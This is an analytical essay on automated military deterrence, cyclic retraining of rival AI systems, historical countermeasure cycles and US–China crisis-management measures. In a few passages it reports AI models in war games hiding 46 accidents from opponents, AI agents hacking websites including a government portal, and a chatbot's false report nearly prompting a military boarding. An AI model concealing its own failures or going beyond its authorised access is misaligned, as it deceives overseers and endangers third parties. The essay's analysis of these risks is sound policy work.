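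Researchers were still arguing about commitment races in 2025 and 2026. An April 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, rejected the worry (ASI means artificial superintelligence). A year later the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. The optimistic view is most plausible for systems that can read and verify each other. It has little bearing on governments that buy automatic weapons while keeping their software secret.

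### Should the United States build a dead hand?

In 2019 the nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They pointed out that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave leaders much less time to respond. An enemy might hope to destroy the president and the command system before anyone could order retaliation, and an automatic response would remove that hope. They repeated the argument in a later essay.

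The United States has never had such a system. It once had rockets that could relay launch orders, much as Perimeter's did, but somebody first had to decide to use them, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. The description of ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* says the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. Geography gives this contrast some support, since the Soviet Union found it hard to deploy missile submarines and relied on heavy land-based missiles, according to Burr and Savranskaya. A country with many hidden submarines has less to fear from a first strike, although it still needs somebody alive to give them orders.

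Opponents also doubt that the software would work. Schwartz and Horowitz note that there is almost no data on nuclear war to train it on, and that machine-learning systems are opaque and could make errors that simple rules like Perimeter's would avoid. An enemy might also break into the system to disable it or set it off, and this could create a new temptation to strike first, which the system is meant to remove. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics, players who had a cyber weapon often used it against the other side's nuclear command system. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with such a weapon went on to launch a nuclear attack.

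Supporters and opponents of a dead hand are weighing the chance of a deliberate first strike against the chance that the system starts a war by mistake. Suppose it would halve the yearly chance of a deliberate first strike, from 0.2% to 0.1%. If an accidental war would be as bad as a deliberate one, the system is worth having only if it starts a war by mistake less than once in 1,000 years. Supporters tend to think the chance of a deliberate strike is high and rising, and opponents doubt that any software could be that reliable. There is no good estimate of either number, but a government can avoid the risk of the system starting a war by not building it, while the risk of a deliberate strike would remain.

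Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that states may be tempted to automate for coercion, but they don't recommend it. Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, has made no public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. If Moscow announced an automatic system, Washington would face the choice in the lock-in game. Building a matching system would be a mistake if the two systems' triggers could ever collide.

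## Do systems retrained against each other settle down or go in circles?

An automatic retaliation rule deters only while it stays in force, but armed forces keep changing their software. When one side fields a better system, the other retrains its own to beat it, and the first side then has to respond. Repeated retraining could bring both systems closer to the best possible play, until further rounds changed very little, or it could take them back to where they started.

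Whether the systems settle down or go in circles depends largely on whether the contest is transitive. In a transitive contest, such as most foot races, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In a non-transitive contest, such as rock-paper-scissors, C can beat A. Go has such cycles too, since KataGo beat strong humans but lost to an adversary that amateurs could beat.

### Winning every update

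Suppose two rival drone fleets, Blue and Red, can each run policy A, B or C. A beats B in 70% of encounters, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. When both fleets run the same policy, each wins half the time. The sides take turns retraining against each other's latest version.

| Event | Blue's policy | Red's policy | Blue's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | A | 50% |
| Red retrains | A | C | 30% |
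| Blue retrains | B | C | 70% |
| Red retrains | B | A | 30% |
| Blue retrains | C | A | 70% |
| Red retrains | C | B | 30% |
| Blue retrains | A | B | 70% |
| Red retrains | A | C | 30% |

The last row matches the second. Each side returns to the same policy every third update, yet every update after Red's first raised the updating side's win rate from 30% to 70%. Engineers on both sides can truthfully report that each new version beat the enemy's current system. If the updates are evenly spaced, each side wins half of all encounters over the cycle, as it did at the start.

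Ratings can make a cycle look like progress. In the Elo system, which chess uses, a 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. If each version beats the previous one 70% of the time and the 12th update returns to the starting policy, adding up the leads puts that policy nearly 1,770 points ahead of itself.

Blue could find the problem by playing its new version against its previous one. Its first update, from A to B, loses to A 70% of the time. Blue could also test against all three policies together, where every version wins exactly half its games. But engineers under pressure from a rival's new system have little reason to run these tests, because nobody fields the old versions any more.

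### When strength and rings combine

Most contests mix cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with ordinary differences in strength. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that any contest in which both sides have the same options, and one side's gain is the other's loss, splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every policy has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the result. In the cyclic part, each policy's wins and losses cancel out across all opponents.

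For example, suppose policy A beats policy B 80% of the time, B beats policy C 70% and C beats A 60%. These are leads of 30, 20 and 10 points over an even 50%. A's average over the three policies, counting zero against itself, is (30 − 10)/3, or 6.7 points, while B and C both average −3.3. A is therefore 10 points stronger on average than either of the others, even though it usually loses to C. Subtracting these differences in strength leaves a cycle in which A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by 20 points.

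Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a policy that looks useless may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. An observer who had seen only A and B would dismiss B, but B is the policy to use if the rival switches to C.

Contests in which players divide limited forces among several places are especially likely to produce cycles. In the game of Colonel Blotto, two players each spread 10 units over three sites, and the player with more units at a site wins it. A split of 4–4–2 beats 3–1–6, which beats 5–0–5, which beats 4–4–2. Balduzzi and colleagues trained programs on this game, and self-play, in which a program trains only against its latest version, produced the worst final program. The full set of versions from self-play, however, did slightly better than two of the three more elaborate methods.

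### The shape of games that people play

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) looked for rings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in nine games, including Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 programs of varying strength, some of which tried to lose, and compared the results of every pairing. Rings were rare among the weakest and strongest programs and common in the middle, so a plot of rings against strength is shaped like a spinning top. On this account, rivals go in circles for a while and then settle as they become very good.

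The circling can last a long time. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. The cycle is contrived, because each policy uses its early stones to signal its identity and then deliberately wins or loses.

They also ran a simple learning procedure that kept a group of past policies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the group on average. With small groups, training went in circles in every game. With groups above a critical size, it reached the best policies in almost all experiments.

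Some games don't have this spinning-top shape. In the disc game, which is purely cyclic, no group size stopped the circling. In Blotto, the rings grew with skill because stronger play required mixing a growing number of different policies. Czarnecki and colleagues suspect that people enjoy games in which practice helps, which would explain why popular games look like tops. Wars aren't selected this way, and allocating interceptors to cities resembles Blotto more than chess, so the reassuring result for Go and StarCraft may not carry over.

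### Training against the past

A system can avoid chasing its rival's latest version by training against many versions at once. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a general method for this, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO plays a pool of policies against each other and works out the equilibrium mixture for the pool. It then trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds it to the pool and repeats.

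In the 70% ring, a pool that starts with A first adds C, which beats A. The equilibrium between A and C is to always play C, so the next policy to join is B, which beats C. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Every policy wins exactly half the time against that mixture, so the procedure stops. A rival would gain nothing by retraining against a fleet that chose at random in this way.

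*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) states that the pool's equilibrium is guaranteed to approach that of the full game as long as new policies keep joining the pool. Lanctot and colleagues warn that the pool may have to include every policy in the game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Large pools also require a lot of computation. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies playing the policies against each other as the step that takes the most computation, and 100 policies on each side make 10,000 pairings.

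*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantees hold only for games between two players with strictly opposed interests. They therefore don't cover deterrence between rivals who both want to avoid war.

In the surprise-attack game, retraining can settle on war even though both sides would prefer peace. Suppose the procedure starts, as Lanctot's does, with a policy that acts at random. The next policy then makes the same choice as the level-1 player, which waits with the original payoffs and strikes with the faster targeting software. Each choice is the best response to itself, so training settles down as promised, on peace in the first case and on war in the second.

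### A league of exploiters

The best-known use of population training is AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Players of the game build armies and see only part of the map. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how an agent trained only against itself can forget how to beat its older versions and end up "chasing its tail".

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues set up a league to keep training from going in circles. Three main agents tried to beat everyone, while nine exploiters looked for weaknesses, some in the main agents and others in the league as a whole. The main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past members of the league (mostly the hardest ones), and 15% against old exploiters and opponents they had forgotten how to beat. Over 44 days the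 league produced almost 900 saved players.

Vinyals and colleagues found little sign of circling when they trained StarCraft II agents against each other, since the mixture of agents that was hardest to exploit consisted mostly of recent ones. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. In a smaller comparison, agents trained by plain self-play earned a high rating but lost more often to their own past versions.

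These results may not carry over to rival states. AlphaStar's human opponents didn't know whom they faced, so the tests didn't measure how it would fare against someone who kept playing it to look for a weakness, as the adversary that beat KataGo did. DeepMind also owned every player in the league. A state can put old versions of its own system in a league, but it can only copy or guess at its rival's.

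### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, the model evolved a new program to beat earlier champions. Training against up to ten past champions, instead of only the last one, reduced the number of three-program rings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77%.

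In both cases, programs became better at beating unfamiliar human-written opponents, so circling doesn't rule out progress. Separate runs also drifted towards similar behaviour, but so slowly that the fitted curve implies full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Training against one fixed opponent worked much worse. On average, a program evolved to beat a single human-written rival won or tied against only 27.9% of the 294 in the set. The pricing programs that lost their high prices when they met new partners had a similar weakness.

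In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write the new policies for a PSRO pool as readable code. The game was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws, where a player can gain an advantage by spotting patterns. After 20 rounds, they tested the resulting policies against 43 programs from past competitions.

| How the pool gained policies | Average points won per match | Points lost to the worst opponent |
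|---|---|---|
| Language model with evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Language model revising its code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Neural networks, the standard method | −108.9 | 423.2 |

The standard method did badly despite its theoretical guarantee, which doesn't cover how good the pool will be after 20 rounds. The language model with evolutionary search lost least to its worst opponent, but it also won much less from weak ones. Its worst-case figure varied by about 20 points between runs, so it may not be safer than the revising model. Still, theory predicts a trade-off between safety and winning from weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each move a third of the time is perfectly safe but wins nothing on average against any opponent.

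Language models also seem to benefit from safety training against an opponent that adapts. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model alternated between trying to provoke harmful answers and learning to resist. Training in both roles reduced the success of attacks by 36% on average compared with the original models, and produced stronger defences than training against a fixed set of attacks.

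Researchers now use these methods in simulated air combat. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains F-16 and A-4 pilots against scripted aircraft, then themselves, then a mixture of opponents. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) is a free simulator for combat beyond visual range that includes scripted opponents. Tan works at China's Air Force Engineering University. Scripted opponents make training easy to start, but *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase and evade each other, warns that they typically produce brittle behaviour and that simple self-play is prone to cycling. In all of this work, one research team controls both sides.

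### Radar, jamming and drones

Rival militaries went through such cycles long before machine learning. On 24 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped strips of metal foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Britain had held the foil back for more than a year, fearing that Germany would copy it. Germany had discovered the same technique and held it back for the same reason. Each side had correctly predicted the other's response, and this delayed the weapon's use.

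After Hamburg, Germany relied more on fighter pilots spotting bombers by eye against the light of fires and searchlights. By the following winter it was using an airborne radar with a longer wavelength, which the existing strips barely affected. In July 1944 a night fighter carrying this radar landed in England by mistake, and the British soon found ways to jam it. Each of these steps took roughly half a year.

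Submarine warfare followed a similar pattern. German U-boats carried receivers that warned them of Allied radar, until the Allies switched in early 1943 to a shorter wavelength that the receivers couldn't detect. For months the German navy, still assuming the Allies used the old wavelength, suspected that the receivers' own emissions were giving the boats away.

The war in Ukraine has had much shorter cycles. Samuel Bendett of the research organisation CNA estimates that both sides develop new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent, told CEPA that the cycle is typically a few months and sometimes a few weeks. Both figures are judgements by people who follow the war closely, not counts of measures and replies. They fit other evidence, including a description of Ukrainian products going from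 prototype to the front "within weeks", quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Interviews that the Australian Army Research Centre collected up to mid-2026 also point to faster cycles.

According to Brull (2026), a company executive with a commercial interest in the field, Ukrainian reconnaissance drones led Russia to improve its jamming and short-range air defence, which prompted further changes. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian radio links that detect jamming as it happens and switch channels automatically. Russia's drones have also become harder to jam, so the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* urges Ukraine to invest in defences that shoot drones down.

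Some of those defences are old. Justin Bronk of the British think tank RUSI, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), recommends helicopters and propeller-driven gunships as an affordable way to intercept attack drones. Cheap, slow drones have made aerial gunnery worthwhile again, much as a rival's switch to C brings B back into use. But the war isn't purely circular, because drones have also gained range and speed, and neither side would want to return to its 2022 equipment.

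### Two sides that both expect to win

In the basic deterrence game, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 2/7, so the defender's system must have a better than 71% chance of failing to respond. If that chance equals the attacker's win rate, an attack right after an update in the 70% ring has an expected payoff of −0.2, and deterrence barely holds. In an 80% ring, the expected payoff is +1.2 right after the attacker's update and −7.2 after the rival's reply. Each update in that ring therefore leaves one side expecting to gain by attacking and knowing that the opportunity will pass.

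Even in the 70% ring, fear of the rival's next chance to attack can be enough to make a side attack first. If the rival attacks when its turn comes, the defender loses 4.6 points on average. A side that sees a 5% chance of this expects to lose 0.23 points by waiting and 0.2 by attacking now, assuming that an attack now would settle the matter. Attacking can therefore look better than waiting even when it isn't profitable, because a shrinking advantage makes waiting look worse.

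Both sides can also believe they are ahead at the same time. Suppose Blue and Red each update every 60 days, 30 days apart, and each needs 10 days to discover the other's update. For 10 of every 30 days, the side that has just fallen behind still trusts its last test, which showed it ahead. In the 80% ring, it would attack expecting to gain 1.2 points, but would lose 7.2 on average.

Outsiders also find relative strength hard to judge. In CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, tactical leaders put Russia marginally ahead in adapting its tactics. The Council on Foreign Relations credits Ukrainian drones with reversing Russia's momentum. Ukrinform's *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War recorded 41 Ukrainian medium-range strikes in January 2026, 61 in February and 115 in March. These accounts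 cover different things at different times, so all of them could be right.

An advantage can also shrink for reasons neither side's engineers control. In January 2026 Russian drone strikes were disrupting Ukrainian logistics, but on 1 February SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite network. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, the block reduced Russia's ability to hit targets at longer range, and Russian forces began looking for substitutes.

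Not knowing who is ahead can help deterrence. A side that admitted it couldn't tell where it stood in the cycle would put its chance of success at 50%, which makes an attack worth −3. The danger comes from trusting a test that was accurate a month ago. An outdated opponent model is worse for Blue than no model, because a fleet tuned to Red's previous version wins 30% of the time, while one that picks a policy at random wins 50%.

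Testing may not keep up with the updates. Trusting a copy of a rival's system to 95% requires 59 correct predictions, which would take about 12 weeks at five recorded encounters a week. The longest update cycle in Bendett's estimate is also about 12 weeks, so the rival would probably have replaced the system before the test ended.

These dangers are smaller for nuclear weapons than for conventional forces or cyberattack. If the attacker loses 1,000 points to retaliation instead of 10, an attack needs a 99.6% chance of success to be worthwhile, and an ordinary lead in a ring gives nowhere near that. Missile submarines also don't have to beat the enemy's latest software to retaliate. An update would matter more if it made the submarines easy to find or disabled the system that sends them orders.

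Faster cycles open more windows for attack but make each one shorter. If each side updates every two months, 12 windows open in a year, and a 1% chance of an attack in each gives an 11% chance of war over the year. But an army that needs two months to mobilise can't use a window that closes after one month. Short cycles therefore give some protection against invasions and much less against attacks by software or drones already in place.

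## What can rivals do to make the interaction less dangerous?

A state can decide how its own system behaves in a confrontation and agree on a few rules with its rival, but it cannot stop the rival from updating its software. Reading each other's code, or agreeing to accept a penalty in place of a war, requires more trust than most rivals have. The measures below require less trust, and governments or markets have already tried several of them.

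### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve certain actions is meant to stop false alarms from turning into attacks. But the person may also refuse to respond to a real attack, which weakens the threat of retaliation.

In the basic deterrence game, a defender can often refuse to retaliate and still deter an attack. Suppose a warning system mistakes peace for an attack 10% of the time and retaliates automatically. Adding an official who blocks nine in ten false alarms, but also refuses to retaliate in 40% of real attacks, would cut mistaken retaliation from 10% to 1%. The chance of retaliation after a real attack would still be 60%, about twice what deterrence needs. Deterrence fails only if the attacker expects the official to refuse after more than about 70% of real attacks.

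The best recent evidence that human approval helps is second-hand. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report based on four sources. An analyst at the US military's special operations command used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and said it did not hold up, and the military called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment. The commentary dates the episode to spring 2026 in its text but September 2025 in its summary, so its details may be unreliable.

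If the account is right, a person prevented a clash, but several others had already acted on the report. The senior analyst, unlike them, went back to the evidence. Officers at the Strategic Air Command could do the same in June 1980 because they had their own sensor data to compare with the warning. A person who approves a decision after seeing only the software's conclusion adds much less protection.

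Human approval also takes time, so states can limit the requirement to defined actions. A warship's crew doesn't have time to approve each shot at incoming missiles, but it can approve firing on another ship, which is usually a slower decision and more dangerous to get wrong.

### Delays and automatic halts

Delays and halts address runaway reactions, in which two systems keep answering each other's moves. The pair of alert systems described earlier, one answering each rise with 95% and the other with 110%, doubles its alert level in about 16 exchanges, or 16 seconds at one exchange a second. A ten-minute delay before each exchange doesn't remove the fault, but it lengthens the doubling time to two hours and forty minutes, which is long enough for somebody to notice.

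Stock markets provide the best evidence on halts. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. In a joint report that September, American market regulators described a feedback loop between trading programs. A fund had set software to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund's software sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

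Then an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover right after the pause, although a single case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. Researchers still dispute how much the fund's program contributed to the crash, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to it through fake orders.

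A halt can also make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. After each pause, investors rushed to sell before the 7% limit closed the market. Regulators dropped the rule after four trading days. Two armed rivals that agreed to freeze their systems at a certain alert level could create the same rush, because a side considering a strike would have to launch it before the freeze.

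A market exchange can also stop everyone at once and cancel trades afterwards, as American exchanges did after the 2010 crash, when they cancelled thousands. No one has this power over two rival states. A state that freezes its own system while its rival's keeps running has committed itself to waiting, and in the surprise-attack game it loses 10 points if the rival strikes.

### Announcements, random responses and hostile tests

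Announcing the threshold at which a system will respond prevents accidental clashes. It also helps a rival that is probing for the threshold, but only a little, because the rival could find a fixed threshold with a few probes anyway.

Responding at random makes the line harder to find, but it can weaken a warning. Suppose a state announces a line at 40 km and responds to 30% of crossings, which is just enough to deter in the basic game. A rival initially thinks it equally likely that the state follows this rule or never responds. Under the rule, five crossings in a row go unanswered 17% of the time. If this happens, the rival thinks there is only a 14% chance that the state follows the rule. Its estimate of *r*, the probability of retaliation, is then about 4%, well below the 30% needed to deter it, so it attacks.

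A state can reduce this problem by always giving the mild responses and leaving only the severe one to chance. If it radios every aircraft that crosses the line, the rival can tell that even an unpunished crossing was noticed. However, the radio calls show the rival how well the state detects aircraft, and they don't prove that the severe response exists.

Testing a system against hostile opponents before fielding it helps fix weaknesses that a rival could exploit. The best evidence comes from the Go experiments, and it is mixed. Retraining stopped known attacks with little effort, but adversaries that could train again found new ones. Tests are more useful for finding runaway reactions, because these depend on a single number, the product of the two sides' reaction rates. If a system answers each rise in the other side's alert level with a rise 95% as large, alert levels run away against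 any opponent whose rate is more than about 105%. At 60%, they stay stable until the opponent's rate passes 167%. The system's owners can find this out by simulating opponents with a wide range of reaction rates, without knowing the real one. But a system that responds mildly may look weak. In Payne's war games, opponents attacked GPT-5.2 after they had learned to expect restraint.

Two rivals can share how they test AI systems without sharing the weaknesses they find. Before the US and Chinese leaders met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, also proposes that the two governments next discuss developers' duties before release.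 Both articles concern commercial models more than weapons, but the same testing methods would apply to weapons.

### Rules for close encounters

In May 1967 an American destroyer and Soviet warships collided twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low near an American aircraft carrier. The two governments responded with the Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in Moscow in May 1972. It requires ships to stay well clear of each other and forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Aircraft may not perform stunts over ships. Each side must give advance notice of exercises that endanger shipping, and the two navies meet every year to discuss complaints.

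The agreement limited only the most dangerous forms of surveillance. Serious incidents became less frequent afterwards, but relations between the two countries also improved for part of that time, so the decline can't be attributed to the agreement alone. Unlike agreements about software, it covered behavior that both sides could observe, since both crews could see and photograph a gun pointed at a ship.

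The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement relies on captains to judge what "well clear" means, because the Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances and the Americans refused. This gap would matter more with automated ships, since software needs a number or something that works like one. If two navies choose different numbers, each side's vessels may seem to the other to be breaking the rule. If they agree on a number and publish it, vessels from both sides can come within a metre of that limit without breaking the rule.

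The United States and China have similar arrangements. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the two countries signed an agreement in 1998 to make military operations at sea and in the air safer. Meetings under it stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024. In November 2026 the two militaries met in Shanghai and reviewed how well they had followed their rules for encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

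The main weakness of such arrangements, as the 20-month gap showed, is that one side can suspend them in protest when accidents are most likely. A rule already written into both sides' software would keep working during a suspension unless either side removed it.

Limits on probing also have a drawback for the side being probed, because a rival that accepts them has fewer ways to check that an announced threshold is real. The rival may then doubt a warning it would have believed after one harmless test.

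### Crisis channels

A crisis channel is meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. The models in Payne's war games had 46 accidents and never disclosed one to an opponent, so the opponents treated the accidents as aggression. The Washington–Moscow hotline was set up in 1963, after messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis had taken hours to arrive.

Such a channel could also help governments explain incidents caused by autonomous software. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the talks, writes that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

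A hotline message is easy to send, even for an attacker. Suppose a state has just suffered an intrusion and thinks there is a 60% chance that it was deliberate and that a strike will follow. In the surprise-attack game it should strike first, since the threshold is 57%. Then the rival calls to say that the intrusion was an accident. If 90% of rivals that had an accident would call, and every attacker would also call and lie, the chance of a coming strike is still about 63%, and the state should still strike first. If only half of attackers would call and lie, the chance falls to 45%, and the state should wait.

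Calls between rivals help most when lying is difficult. One side could ask the other to back up what it says with a step that would undermine a planned attack, such as recalling its aircraft or switching off the system responsible. Regular contact may also help, because officials who know their counterparts can compare a call with earlier ones. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing should develop a habit of talking before they need an emergency line.

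A communication channel can also make it harder to commit to a threat. In the game of chicken, a driver who can't be reached can't be persuaded to swerve. Similarly, a state trying to lock in a threat before its rival does has a reason to ignore its rival's messages.

### Safeguards that weaken each other

Any one of these measures may leave enough of a threat to deter an attack, even if several together do not. The table starts with a defender whose automatic system detects 95% of attacks, then adds safeguards one at a time. The percentages are illustrative.

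| Safeguard added | Chance of retaliation after a real attack |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| An official who approves 70% of real cases | 67% |
| A delay that leaves the forces a 60% chance of surviving | 40% |
| A random rule that retaliates 70% of the time | 28% |

The last step takes the defender just below the 29% that the basic game requires. Different offices might add the three safeguards in different years, and each office could show that its own measure was harmless.

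The chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack depends heavily on how severe the retaliation would be. If the attacker would lose 1,000 points instead of 10, a 0.4% chance is enough. A nuclear state whose forces can survive an attack can therefore adopt all three safeguards and still deter one. A state that relies on conventional weapons has much less room to reduce the chance of retaliation.

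Delaying retaliation can weaken deterrence. If waiting ten minutes lets a first strike destroy every missile and command post, the chance of retaliation is zero, and no threatened punishment, however severe, will deter the attack. Delay is safer for submarines, which an enemy can't easily find, and most dangerous for missiles in known silos. A state with vulnerable forces would have to protect them before it could safely delay its response.

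### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed at a meeting in Peru that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification and did not cover warning systems or software used to advise the people who decide.

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover American export controls on advanced chips. Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, China announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The American and Chinese statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater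 Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", and neither statement defines an incident.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements don't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to Huxiu, the two sides still disagree over who decides when an incident is serious enough to report, and China is resisting a threshold set by the United States alone. Announcing a response threshold raises the same problem. A high threshold lets each side keep quiet about most accidents, while a low one requires each side to report its own software's failures to a rival that might exploit them.

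The two governments had agreed to hold the next exchange in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site udn, reports that they set it for the 27th. Caixin's commentary of 24 November still lists it as upcoming, and no public account confirms that it took place.

The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one sentence he referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different promises. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to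 steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, without mentioning the military.

Separately, the US and Chinese militaries have a new working group on crisis communications, which first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The record isn't encouraging, since Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 and the two sides have used it little since agreeing to restore it in November 2023.

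Experts outside government have proposed more detailed measures. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants have recommended that the U.S. and Chinese governments classify AI failures and incidents together, exchange principles for testing military systems, notify each other of exercises that use AI, and agree on what to say when an AI-enabled platform does something its owners didn't intend. A shared classification would answer the question the September statements left open. Notice of exercises would extend a rule from the Incidents at Sea Agreement to software. No government has tried these measures with AI systems.

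### Doubts about control, speed and timing

Sceptics question whether human control can be verified. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. A launch order looks the same from outside whether an officer studied the evidence for ten minutes or approved the order in two seconds. In the missile example, where two states each promised to hold back, inspections had to catch at least a third of violations to deter cheating. Inspections for human control would catch almost none.

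Even an honest government could keep a promise of human involvement in lethal decisions in very different ways. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. If an admiral orders a blockade by autonomous ships in March and one of them sinks a vessel in April, a human was involved in some sense. The promise may still be worth having because it gives officers and legislators in each country something to hold their own government to, though it gives the rival much less.

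It is also doubtful that either side would accept slower systems. Kitsch Liao, an associate director at the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide faster than its adversaries. He also warned that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Slowing down together would help both sides in the surprise-attack game, where faster targeting lowered the threshold for striking first from 57% to 40%. But each side would be tempted to keep its own speed, and a software update could remove a delay in minutes. Physical delays, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, take longer to undo, and a satellite might detect the change.

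Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, any slowdown will have to come from measures that a state finds worth adopting on its own, such as requiring human approval when its forces can survive an attack.

A simpler objection to the hotline is that phone calls are too slow. The fast traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, and two automated systems could fight a whole engagement before an official picked up the receiver. Letting the systems message each other directly would be fast enough, but an attacker could easily exploit a system that stood down whenever it received the right message. A hotline is more useful before an engagement, for announcing exercises and updates, and after one, when each government has to decide whether to send more forces. It helps after an engagement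 only if the systems have stopped, which depends on the automatic halts that rivals find so hard to agree on.
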